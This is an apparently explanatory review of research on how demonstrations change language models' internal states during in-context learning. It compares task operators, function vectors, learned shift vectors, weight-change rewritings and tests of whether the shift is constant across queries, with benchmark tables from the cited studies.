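| Plurals | 0.0 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Deduplicate | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
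| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 |

The gap is widest on Reverse. On Deduplicate, function vectors did nearly as well as the operator in this model, averaging 55.8% over ten random draws of demonstrations, against the operator's 63.9%. But on both Llama models they scored only 2.3%.

As the averages improve, the operator's accuracy seems to move towards the model's accuracy with demonstrations. When Xiong and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 8 to 32 on Llama 3.1 8B, the operator's accuracy on Deduplicate rose from 19.5% to 28.1%, towards the model's 37.5% with demonstrations. On Reverse, it fell from 56.3% to 51.6%, towards the model's 48.4%. A method that only improved performance would not be expected to get worse on Reverse. With only 128 test items per task, though, these differences are barely larger than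 the sampling error.

The match also depends on the prompt's layout. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the labels "Input" and "Output" with an arrow, Qwen3-8B scored 35.2% on Deduplicate with demonstrations but only 7.8% with the operator.

An operator built from GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 from 23.6% to 51.2%, the same score as with an operator built from MATH500 itself. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the operator captures a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning, but some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish within the token limit and give its answer in the right form. They cut off each response at 512 tokens and scored whatever followed the words "The answer is". Every demonstration ends with that phrase, but the zero-shot prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" and doesn't mention it.

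Replaying the averages takes about as much computing as a zero-shot run. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, processing eight demonstrations from scratch took nine times as much. Storing the model's keys and values for the demonstrations avoids almost all of the extra computing but requires more than eight times the memory.

### How stable are the scale and the vector?

Averaging can work only if w and b don't vary much where it matters. Xiong and colleagues checked this on three tasks in all four models. For each head, layer and token position, they compared w and b across 32 queries. The standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean at 81% of these sites, and the b vectors for different queries had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at 92% of them. The choice of demonstrations also made little difference. When they built two operators from separate sets of eight demonstrations,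 the w values had a correlation above 0.96 in every model and task, and the b vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.95.

These figures weight every site equally, but most sites hardly affect the answer. On Deduplicate in Llama 3.1 8B, going from 8 to 24 prompts left both stability measures almost unchanged but raised accuracy from 19.5% to 28.9%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra prompts improved the estimates at a few sites that strongly affect the answer. Average stability could therefore be high even if those sites vary substantially.

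To find the important sites, they switched off the edit at one site (a layer and token) at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the output it had given with demonstrations. On Reverse and Uppercase, keeping only the top 20% of sites gave nearly the full accuracy, but the top 1% was usually not enough. Some of the averaged edits lowered accuracy, since keeping only the top 20% on Deduplicate in Qwen3-8B raised it from 65.6% to 82.8%, which is higher than the model scored with demonstrations.

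More demonstrations can make the averages worse. As their number grows, they take up more of the attention and w falls towards zero, which Xiong and colleagues think makes the replay noisier. On Reverse and Deduplicate, the operator's accuracy rose and then fell as demonstrations were added. When the researchers split 64 demonstrations into batches of eight and averaged the resulting operators, Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.1% on Deduplicate, compared with 28.1% from a single batch.

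### Does the scaling do any work?

Besides rescaling, the Task Operator differs from a function vector in that it edits every layer and every token, while a function vector edits one layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues tested the scale and the vector separately, editing only the template tokens. For the vector-only version, they set w to 1 and used the mean of u − u' as the vector. For the scale-only version, they set b to zero and refitted w by least squares. The table also gives the function vector's scores on the same model, in per cent.

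| Task | Zero-shot | Scale and vector | Scale only | Vector only | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plurals | 0.0 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deduplicate | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 34.9 | 73.2 |
| MATH500 | 23.6 | 47.2 | 31.4 | 10.2 | 26.0 |
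| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 15.2 |

Scaling alone and adding the vector alone both score zero on all five word and letter tasks. Xiong and colleagues conclude that scaling is essential and that addition is not enough by itself. This looks like serious evidence against a constant shift, because the vector-only version adds exactly each head's mean shift.

The conclusion can't extend to every additive vector, because a function vector is purely additive and reached 94.5% on Uppercase in the same model (last column). On Deduplicate, it did better than the scale and vector combined at the template tokens. It failed on Translation in this model, but in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 64.1%, against 71.1% with demonstrations.

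The vector-only edit also seems to damage the model. On GSM8K it cut accuracy from 74.5% to 34.9%, whereas an edit with no effect would have left accuracy near the zero-shot score. A plausible reason is that each mean shift comes from runs in which all the earlier layers had processed the demonstrations. When every layer is edited at once, an error in one layer alters the input to the next, where another slightly wrong vector is added. A function vector is added only once, and the remaining layers then run as usual. The ablation therefore shows that adding the mean shift in every head of every layer fails, but this is only one way of adding a constant vector.

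The failure of scaling alone on the word and letter tasks is less surprising. The prompt "Input: wait Output:" doesn't mention French, and scaling down attention heads adds no information from the demonstrations. On GSM8K, where the question itself states the task, scaling alone did as well as scaling combined with the vector.

Much of the operator's advantage on Reverse comes from the tokens it edits. When it edited only template tokens, it scored 7.8% in Qwen3-4B. Adding the generated tokens hardly helped (8.6%), adding the query's tokens instead raised the score to 18.0%, and adding both gave 39.1%. That makes sense for a task that moves every letter. But Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with edits at all tokens, so their results don't show how much of the 39.1% depends on scaling.

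### Learned shifts in models that handle images

Research on models that handle images as well as text starts from the same identity. Demonstrations with images take up many tokens, so there is a strong incentive to replace them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, group the terms differently. Let μ = 1 − w be the share of attention on the demonstrations, and let d be the head's output if it attended only to them, so that b = μd. Then

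u = u' + μ (d − u').

They call the last term a shift vector. In the example with "Corn", μ is 0.75 and the shift vector is again (−1.25, 1.25). The same equation can therefore describe demonstrations as a shift or as a rescaling plus a vector, depending on where one puts the brackets.

In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) took the simplest option and replaced the demonstrations with one constant vector per layer, multiplied by a learned weight. They added each vector to its layer's output in Idefics-9B. They trained the vectors on 8,000 questions about images, both to match the model's output probabilities with 32 demonstrations and to give the correct answers. On VQAv2, a broad set of such questions, accuracy was 29.3% zero-shot, 56.2% with 32 demonstrations and 58.5% with the learned vectors. On OK-VQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, the figures were 30.5%, 48.5% and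 50.1%.

So a set of constant vectors can outperform the demonstrations it replaces, but here that depended on training the vectors on correct answers. When Peng and colleagues trained them only to match the model's behaviour with demonstrations, accuracy dropped to 54.8% and 46.9%, slightly below that of the demonstrations themselves. They also compared how the vectors and real demonstrations shifted the state of the first answer token. The average cosine between the two shifts was 0.74 on VQAv2 and 0.83 on OK-VQA, much higher than for the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues (0.49 and 0.33), though a cosine of 0.74 still corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees.

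Jiang and colleagues moved the vector into the attention heads. Their method, MimIC, replaces d − u' with a learned vector for each head and uses a small linear layer to predict μ from the query, so the added vector has a fixed direction within a head but its length varies. MimIC does not fully match the rescaling view, because the term −μu' in the exact formula removes part of each query's own output, and a fixed direction can remove only what those outputs have in common.

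With 1,000 training examples, MimIC scored 59.6% on VQAv2 and 52.1% on OK-VQA in the same model, against 53.7% and 46.1% for LIVE's constant vectors. In an ablation, Jiang and colleagues also fixed the length, which left a constant vector in every head. Accuracy fell to 58.0% and 50.9%, so letting the length vary with the query had added between one and two points. The constant version still scored more than four points above LIVE, and it also scored above the 32 demonstrations. Most of MimIC's advantage over LIVE therefore comes from other changes, such as giving each head its own vector.

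MimIC's training pulls the hidden states in every layer towards those of the ICL run, but they remain far apart. On VQAv2, the average distance from the states with 32 demonstrations was 43.0 for the zero-shot model, 33.8 for LIVE and 30.2 for MimIC. MimIC outperforms in-context learning even though it closes only 30% of the distance. Although its accuracy is good evidence that learned vectors are useful, it is weak evidence that demonstrations have the same effect inside the model as those vectors.

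The March 2026 paper *HIFICL* rejects learning a shift and instead proposes giving each head eight learned pairs of keys and values, which act as imaginary demonstration tokens. The head attends to them through its ordinary softmax, so the attention calculation produces new values of w and b for each query. To limit the number of parameters, the method builds each set of keys and values from two thin matrices.

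On Idefics2, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the imaginary demonstrations scored 72.1% on VQAv2, compared with 69.3% for MimIC, 67.6% for LIVE and 66.2% for eight real demonstrations. On OK-VQA, they scored 59.6% and MimIC scored 58.7%. On a LLaVA model, the VQAv2 scores were nearly equal, at 74.7% for the imaginary demonstrations, 74.4% for MimIC and 74.2% for LIVE, which uses only a constant vector per layer. On OK-VQA with the same model, the imaginary demonstrations led MimIC by about two points.

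The most relevant experiment in *HIFICL* removes the scaling by setting the factor w to 1. Idefics2's accuracy then fell from 72.1% to 70.1% on VQAv2 and from 59.6% to 58.5% on OK-VQA. *HIFICL* describes this version as a simpler linear shift and takes the drop as support for the nonlinear view. But this version still computes b with the softmax, so the vector it adds can change direction and length with every query. The experiment therefore shows that scaling contributes one or two points of accuracy, but doesn't test a constant shift.

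The method is also weak evidence about what demonstrations do, because it is trained only on correct answers, without any demonstrations. When the experimenters added the objective of matching a model that was given demonstrations, accuracy on VQAv2 dropped to 70.1%. LoRA, the restricted form of weight update, is not designed to imitate attention to demonstrations. In a supplementary comparison, it still did better than the method in four of six tests once the experimenters gave it a more suitable size, though it used about four times as many parameters.

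### The same effect as a change of weights

An exact formula can also describe demonstrations as a temporary change to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP when the model has only the query, and a + δ the vector that reaches it when the context is present. If the MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W, they look for a change ΔW that makes up for removing the context:

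(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ).

One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / |a|²,

because multiplying it by a gives back Wδ. This matrix has rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, and of all the solutions it has the smallest entries overall, as measured by the sum of their squares. In blocks that also carry a past the MLP, as most do, a + δ has to reach the output directly too. Dherin and colleagues add δ to the MLP's final bias to achieve this. They prove that such changes can reproduce the effect of the context in every layer, and in a ten-layer transformer the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

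These weight changes describe a different computation with the same output, and the model's actual weights stay fixed. The paper also presents the changes, token by token, as steps of gradient descent, but the model doesn't carry out those steps either. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way, and that the interesting part is what each step contains.

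Their ΔW would depend on the query even if the shift were constant, so this dependence doesn't count against a constant shift. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged and that the context always adds δ = (0,2). For a query with a = (1,0), the formula gives a ΔW with a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. For a query with a = (0,1), the 2 is in the lower right corner.

A matrix with a 2 in both lower corners works for both queries, but the formula never produces it because it isn't the smallest solution for either. Dherin and colleagues show that, whenever δ has an effect, a given query has infinitely many rank-1 solutions. These all give the same answer for that query but can give different answers for others. Whether the weight change looks fixed or variable therefore depends partly on which solution one chooses.

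Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the result to current designs such as Gemma and Llama, which have no biases to absorb δ. In Gemma, they instead change a learned vector that multiplies the MLP's output number by number. If one number in the output is 3 before this multiplication and the context should add 6, they raise the multiplier by 2. This rescaling has the same effect on the hidden state as the addition in the older design.

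Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using a prompt that asked for a Mars weather forecast from an annoyed robot. The altered model without the prompt gave possible next tokens almost the same scores as the original model with the prompt. But they first had to run the original model on the full prompt to find the states to reproduce, and they recalculated the weights for every new token. The procedure would therefore work just as well if the effect of the demonstrations changed completely from one query to the next.

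An exact rewriting fits each query separately, as does the identity that defines the shift, so it can't show whether the shift is constant. It can even make a constant effect look variable, as the weight formula does, or have a constant w and b while the shift varies, as in the corn and lime example. To test for constancy, a researcher has to fix some quantity on one set of queries and measure how well it predicts the model's behaviour on others.

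Dherin and colleagues do this on a small scale with what they call a thought patch, a single weight change fitted by least squares to as many as 100 queries that share a context. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model's error on new queries fell as they fitted the patch to more queries. This supports a fixed weight change as an approximation in a very simple model. It isn't evidence for a fixed shift, because the patch multiplies a vector that depends on the query.

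## The view that demonstrations select a computation

The formulas for rescaling and for weight changes describe how attention to the demonstrations changes the hidden state. The selection view is mainly about how the later layers turn that state into an answer, which the formulas don't describe. On this view, the vector that the early layers produce only has to specify the task, such as naming a food's colour, and need not contain anything about a particular answer like yellow.

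### Overwriting the arrow's state

Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as two steps. The first turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ without using the query x, and the second computes the answer from x and θ without using the demonstrations:

answer = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

A transformer need not work this way. At every layer, the final arrow can attend to both the demonstrations and the query, so θ could depend on the query, and later layers could use the demonstrations directly. The experiment with the dummy query "Plum" prevents both, because the saved state contains no information about the real query and the run that receives it has no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly.

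They used 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, and chose the layer for the swap on separate data. On average, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a saved state, they reached only 10% to 20%. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the results on half of the tasks were, in per cent:

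| Task | Query alone | Saved state | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| Lower to upper case | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| English to French | 15 | 70 | 84 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | 19 | 74 | 80 |

Some losses were much larger than the average suggests. In the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, accuracy on English to Spanish was 76% with demonstrations but 26% with the saved state. But on the next-letter task, five of the seven models did better with the saved state than with the demonstrations it came from.

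In an ordinary run the demonstrations are still in the prompt, and the later layers might use them even if they don't need to. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of one task and overwriting the arrow's state with one saved from another. With a saved state for capitalising, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time, despite demonstrations of giving the next letter. With a saved state for picking the first item in a list, it picked the first 78% of the time, despite demonstrations of picking the last. With a saved state for the "-ing" form, it produced that form 95% of the time, despite demonstrations of the past tense.

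Overwriting the arrow's state removed any information from the demonstrations that it had picked up in the lower layers, so these figures suggest that the upper layers mostly didn't restore it. However, Hendel and colleagues report only how often the model followed the saved state. The other 22% or 23% of answers in the first two pairs could be ordinary mistakes or could come from the demonstrations.

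The saved states can sometimes be decoded into words related to the task. Applying LLaMA 13B's unembedding to its saved state for French to English gives a list of likely words that includes "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The same procedure in Pythia 12B gives mostly word fragments and common words such as "in" and "and", although that model's saved state also works reasonably well (68% against 80%).

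### Why overwriting doesn't test addition

Overwriting replaces the zero-shot state along with the shift, so these results are weak evidence on whether the shift is constant. The shifts for "Plum" and "Corn" could be very different, and the saved state would still work if it specified the task. Even if the shift were the same for every query, accuracy would collapse if the later layers depended on what the arrow had already gathered about corn, because overwriting would erase that information. The 80% to 90% figure is good evidence that these models can keep the task and the query apart, but it doesn't show that the demonstrations add a fixed vector to the zero-shot state.

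### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues did add their vector to the zero-shot state. To build it, they first looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They ran the model on 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then ran it on prompts with shuffled answers. During these runs they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the intact prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

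effect of head = P(right answer, with the average output) − P(right answer, with the original output).

This procedure is a form of causal mediation analysis. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and even the strongest raised the probability by only about 0.05 on average across 18 tasks. Todd and colleagues took the ten strongest, most of which attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, and added up their average outputs for a task t:

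v_t = Σ_(ten heads) (average output of the head on task t).

This sum is the function vector. The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. For larger models, Todd and colleagues used between 20 and 100 heads.

They added the function vector to the last token's state about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

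| Model | Added vector | Query alone | Shuffled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Average state | 9.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Function vector | 57.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 6.7 | 32.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Function vector | 57.1 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | None | 8.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Function vector | 83.8 | 96.5 |

These tests include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is roughly the share of the demonstrations' success that the vector recovers. Without this filter, GPT-J's accuracy was only slightly lower on a few tasks. If an answer has several tokens, only the first counts. On 34 further tasks, the function vector reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2, though in GPT-J it had little effect on a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

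The average state probably does so much worse because it contains everything the prompts have in common, not just the task. Adding it to a zero-shot state that already contains much of the same information produces a state far from any that the later layers normally receive.

A function vector is closer to the offset hypothesis than a saved state is, but it still isn't the mean shift. It leaves out 438 of GPT-J's heads and all of its MLPs, and Todd and colleagues don't subtract what the ten heads would have produced without demonstrations. Some of the ten heads are in layers 12 and 24, so when Todd and colleagues add the vector at layer 9, it includes output that the model wouldn't have computed yet when reading real demonstrations. The result shows that adding one fixed vector to the zero-shot state is often enough to make the model do the task, but it doesn't show that h_ICL(x) equals h_ZS(x)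 plus that vector at any layer.

Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output in the head's own layer. On most of the six tasks, this worked about as well as adding the whole sum at once. By contrast, when Xiong and colleagues added the mean shift in every head of every layer, the model scored zero on all five word and letter tasks. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fixed additions in several layers aren't harmful in themselves and become harmful only when they cover all the heads.

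These figures date from 2023 and come from models that are now old. Xiong and colleagues have since retested both methods on Qwen3 and Llama 3. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds a separate function vector from each prompt instead of an average over many. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) returned to the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues. They trained two vectors on correct answers and added them to the input embeddings, which outperformed both older methods as well as 15 demonstrations.

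### Outside the original format

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences, which suggests that they do more than restore the format of a question-and-answer prompt. Todd and colleagues put query words into sentences such as 'The word "x", means' and added the antonym vector at the last token and at every token GPT-J generated after it. The right antonym appeared within five tokens 55.2% of the time, against 1.5% without the vector. Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the vector gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, for example calling "injure" a synonym for "heal".

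Other vectors carried over less evenly. The past-tense vector worked 67.2% of the time in one sentence and 16.1% in another. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French, even though the demonstrations showed only single-word translations. Across twenty other question-and-answer layouts, accuracy on the six tasks averaged 40.0% with a vector and 6.2% without one. So the vectors don't depend on one layout, though they lose some of their effect when the layout changes.

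### The antonym argument

Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors can't work only by the word arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues found in the later layers. If they did, the vector for capitals would raise the scores of all capital cities equally. Todd and colleagues' main counterexample is antonyms.

Suppose that adding one offset v to the vector for "hot" gave the vector for "cold". The relation holds in both directions, so v would have to satisfy

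hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so v is zero. Then "hot" and "cold" have the same vector, which contradicts the assumption that they are different words.

The proof requires a model to produce exactly the vector for "cold", but the model only needs to give "cold" the highest score. A similar argument works for scores if the model tends to repeat the query when it has no demonstrations. For example, the state for "hot" might give "hot" a score of 10 and "cold" a score of 7, and the state for "cold" might give the reverse. A vector added just before the unembedding changes each word's score by a fixed amount. No single vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", because it would have to raise the score of "cold" by more than 3 points relative to "hot" in the first case and lower it by more than 3 points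 in the second.

A fixed vector can still produce antonyms if the zero-shot state already ranks the antonym above the query, because the vector then only has to lift both words above the rest of the vocabulary. This is plausible, since GPT-J produced the right antonym for 43% of words in Hendel and colleagues' experiments when the prompt was just the word and an arrow. Antonyms alone are therefore a less decisive example than they appear in the proof.

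Todd and colleagues also tested longer cycles. In the "next item" task, Monday leads to Tuesday, and seven steps lead back to Monday, so an exact offset would have to satisfy 7v = 0. Without demonstrations, GPT-J repeated the queries "Sunday", "December" and "z". With the next-item vector it answered "Monday", "January" and "a", and with a previous-item vector it answered "Saturday", "November" and "y". Both vectors raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2.

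Todd and colleagues recorded which tokens gained the most log-probability when they added the vector for capitals. For "South Africa", the largest gains went to the first tokens of Pretoria, Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. For "Syria", Damascus gained most, with Raqqa and Aleppo near the top. London gained much less in both cases (1.3 for South Africa, against 4.7 for the start of Pretoria). If the vector had acted directly on the scores, the same tokens would have gained most for every country, apart from small effects of the final normalisation. They publish only a few such examples, but these are the clearest sign that later layers turn the same vector into something different for each query. The lists also include cities that aren't capitals, so those layers seem to retrieve something broader than the demonstrated relation.

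Applying the unembedding to a function vector shows which words it would favour directly. For the capital cities task, these include Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that favour the same 100 words in nearly the same proportions. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one, and accuracy on capitalisation fell from 70.5% to 5.7%. On capital cities, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%. Favouring a set of words may therefore explain much of the vector's effect on the capital cities task, but it explains almost none of its effect on antonyms.

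Function vectors also had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them near the end of the network, as expected if they depend on the layers that follow to change the output.

The argument rules out only a constant vector that acts on word scores with no nonlinear steps in between. It allows a constant shift in the middle of the network, such as the antonym vector, which Todd and colleagues add unchanged for every query.

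### Combining tasks by addition

If function vectors specify tasks, adding and subtracting them might specify new ones. Todd and colleagues gave models lists of words and extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first item. They then computed a vector for naming the capital of the last item:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy.

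For a list that ends in "France", this vector should produce "Paris". The results were mixed. The table shows percentage accuracy, this time measured on all queries, for GPT-J and Llama 2 (70 billion parameters).

| Task on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Computed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the capital | Llama 2 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
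| Capitalise the first letter | GPT-J | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise the first letter | Llama 2 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Past tense | GPT-J | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Past tense | Llama 2 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Translate into French | GPT-J | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Translate into French | Llama 2 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

In GPT-J, the computed vector beat the extracted one on seven of eight tasks and beat the demonstrations on three. But the results don't improve steadily with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the computed vector for capitals scored 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted one. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when the two halves of a task, finding a word and transforming it, rely on separate mechanisms.

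*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with two models that handle images, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Vectors extracted for relations such as "above" and "left of" improved accuracy without demonstrations. With weighted sums of these vectors, the models also solved analogies with relations that had no vector of their own. The demonstrations were a weak baseline, since four of them got OpenFlamingo to only 9.7% accuracy on artificial images and Qwen3-VL to 26.8%.

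Vectors for two tasks could combine well by addition even if the actual shift from the zero-shot state varied greatly from query to query within each task. Evidence that task vectors can be added together therefore doesn't show that in-context learning adds a fixed shift.

### A task signal in a small network

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms the task vector or uses it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain both for networks small enough to trace in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The network saw part of a sequence and had to predict the next state, so the chain corresponds to the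 task and the current state to the query.

When the number of chains was small, the network memorised their tables. Its first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the attention in its second layer averaged these vectors over the whole sequence:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state).

The last MLP then computed the prediction from φ and the current state. Gibson and colleagues took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on one sequence, and replaced φ with the value from another chain's sequence. The network predicted from the other chain's table, using the row for the current state of its own sequence.

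This patch is more precise than overwriting the arrow's whole state, because it replaces only φ, and the current state reaches the last MLP by a separate path. It also shows that two of the competing views can both be true, since the context in this network selects a computation by adding a nearly constant vector. That vector is φ, which the network adds to the hidden state like any attention output. Because φ is an average over a long sequence, it hardly depends on the current state. The MLP that receives it is nonlinear, so the same φ leads to a different prediction for each current state.

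The network selected among tables it had already stored. Gibson and colleagues found that a linear readout of φ could identify which chain had produced the sequence, but recovered less accurately how often each pair of states had occurred. When they trained on more than about 94 chains, the network first learned a different method, which was to search the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and copy what had followed them. This method also works for chains the network has never seen. It doesn't need φ, and what attention adds to the hidden state now depends on the current state.

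Language models appear to do something similar when the demonstrations define a rule they can't have stored. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the hidden state of the label that follows it. About 90 heads in the upper layers then attend from the final arrow, which follows the query sentence, to the labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy those labels.

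To locate the labels, Gao and Gao first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reversed the model's preference. They then kept the original prompt and transplanted only the values that attention heads read at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. This produced 86% of the effect of the full swap, so much of the information from the demonstrations was still at their own tokens well past the middle of the network, and not yet in the arrow's state. If someone overwrote the arrow's state at an earlier layer and removed the demonstrations, these heads would have no labels to copy. The heads also copy "foo" for one class of query and "bar" for the other, so they can't add the same vector to the arrow's state for every query.

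## Is the shift the same for every query?

Gröger and colleagues ran a broader test than Gao and Gao's. They used 18 models, and most of the behaviours and tasks were ones a model can learn before it sees any demonstrations. They measured how much of the demonstrations' benefit the average shift (the shared component) could supply by itself, and how much of the benefit remained when they removed it.

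### Keeping and removing the average shift

Each prompt began with four demonstrations of a trait (answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic), a transformation (copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it only if a condition holds), or a map from inputs to answers (a letter cipher or an arbitrary table). For 40 queries, Gröger and colleagues recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer, with and without the demonstrations, and averaged the differences to get one vector per layer. They chose a common multiplier of 0.5, 1 or 2 for these vectors, then added the scaled vectors at every token while the model processed new queries without demonstrations. In the removal test, they kept the demonstrations in the prompt and subtracted the vectors at every token.

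They repeated the experiment on four standard tasks: AG News, SST-2, OpenBookQA (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). For these tasks, they averaged over 300 queries and chose among six multipliers from 0.05 to 2. In all these runs, they also trained a LoRA, the restricted kind of weight update, and tested it with only its own shared component.

The table shows the percentage of the gain over a bare query that remained after each edit, with 95% intervals in parentheses. A value of 100 means the full gain remained, 0 means the model did no better than with the bare query, and a negative value means it did worse.

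| Edit | Traits | Transformations | Standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: shared component alone | 64 (47 to 92) | 46 (40 to 52) | 42 (26 to 58) |
| Demonstrations: shared component removed | −25 (−43 to −11) | −2 (−2 to −1) | 39 (17 to 57) |
| Demonstrations: random vector removed | 15 (−4 to 34) | 14 (3 to 27) | 80 (71 to 87) |
| LoRA: shared component alone | 87 (82 to 91) | 89 (82 to 95) | 83 (75 to 89) |

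The maps are missing because the demonstrations raised the score on them by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt contained the whole table of answers. On the traits, the demonstrations raised the score by 0.30, and the shared component alone raised it by about 0.19. On the transformations, the increases were 0.60 and about 0.28.

So one vector per layer provides a good part of the benefit, but much less than all of it. This is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' finding that each head's scale and vector hardly vary between queries, because a head with a constant scale and vector can still shift each query differently.

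Results vary widely around the averages. The demonstrations raised the pirate score by 0.11 and the grumpy-critic score by 0.05, while the shared component alone pushed both below the score for a bare query. These figures imply that the shared component kept roughly nine tenths of the gain on the other two traits, French and bullet points. The pirate and critic scores are also poor measures, because they count words in common with a reference answer. In four models, 87% to 99% of the answers given with demonstrations contained pirate language, but they lost points because their wording differed from the reference. On the transformations, the shared component kept from 22% of the gain in Qwen2.5-7B to 74% in Qwen3.5-9B.

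On the standard tasks, four demonstrations raised accuracy by a median of only 3.3 percentage points, and in one run they lowered it by 27 points. The shared component kept about half of the gain on AG News and SST-2, where a fixed vector can help by correcting a bias between a few labels, but only 20% on OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, the demonstrations raised accuracy too little to calculate a meaningful percentage. With 16 demonstrations, the shared component kept 41% of the gain overall, nearly the same share as with four. A random vector of the same length lowered accuracy, so the direction of the shared component matters.

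### How far to trust the removal test

Removing the shared component eliminated the whole gain on the traits and transformations. This may not show that the model depends on that component, because subtracting a random vector of the same length left only 15% of the gain on the traits and 14% on the transformations. By this comparison, the size of the edit alone could account for about two thirds of the damage on the traits and more than four fifths on the transformations.

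The contrast is clearer on the standard tasks, where removing a random vector left 80% of the gain and removing the shared component left 39%. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the behaviours, though, because Gröger and colleagues subtracted the vector at full length on the behaviours but on the standard tasks scaled it by the multiplier they had chosen for adding it. Even with that multiplier, the model gave the same label to every input in 35 of 216 runs on the standard tasks, and at full length it did so in every run.

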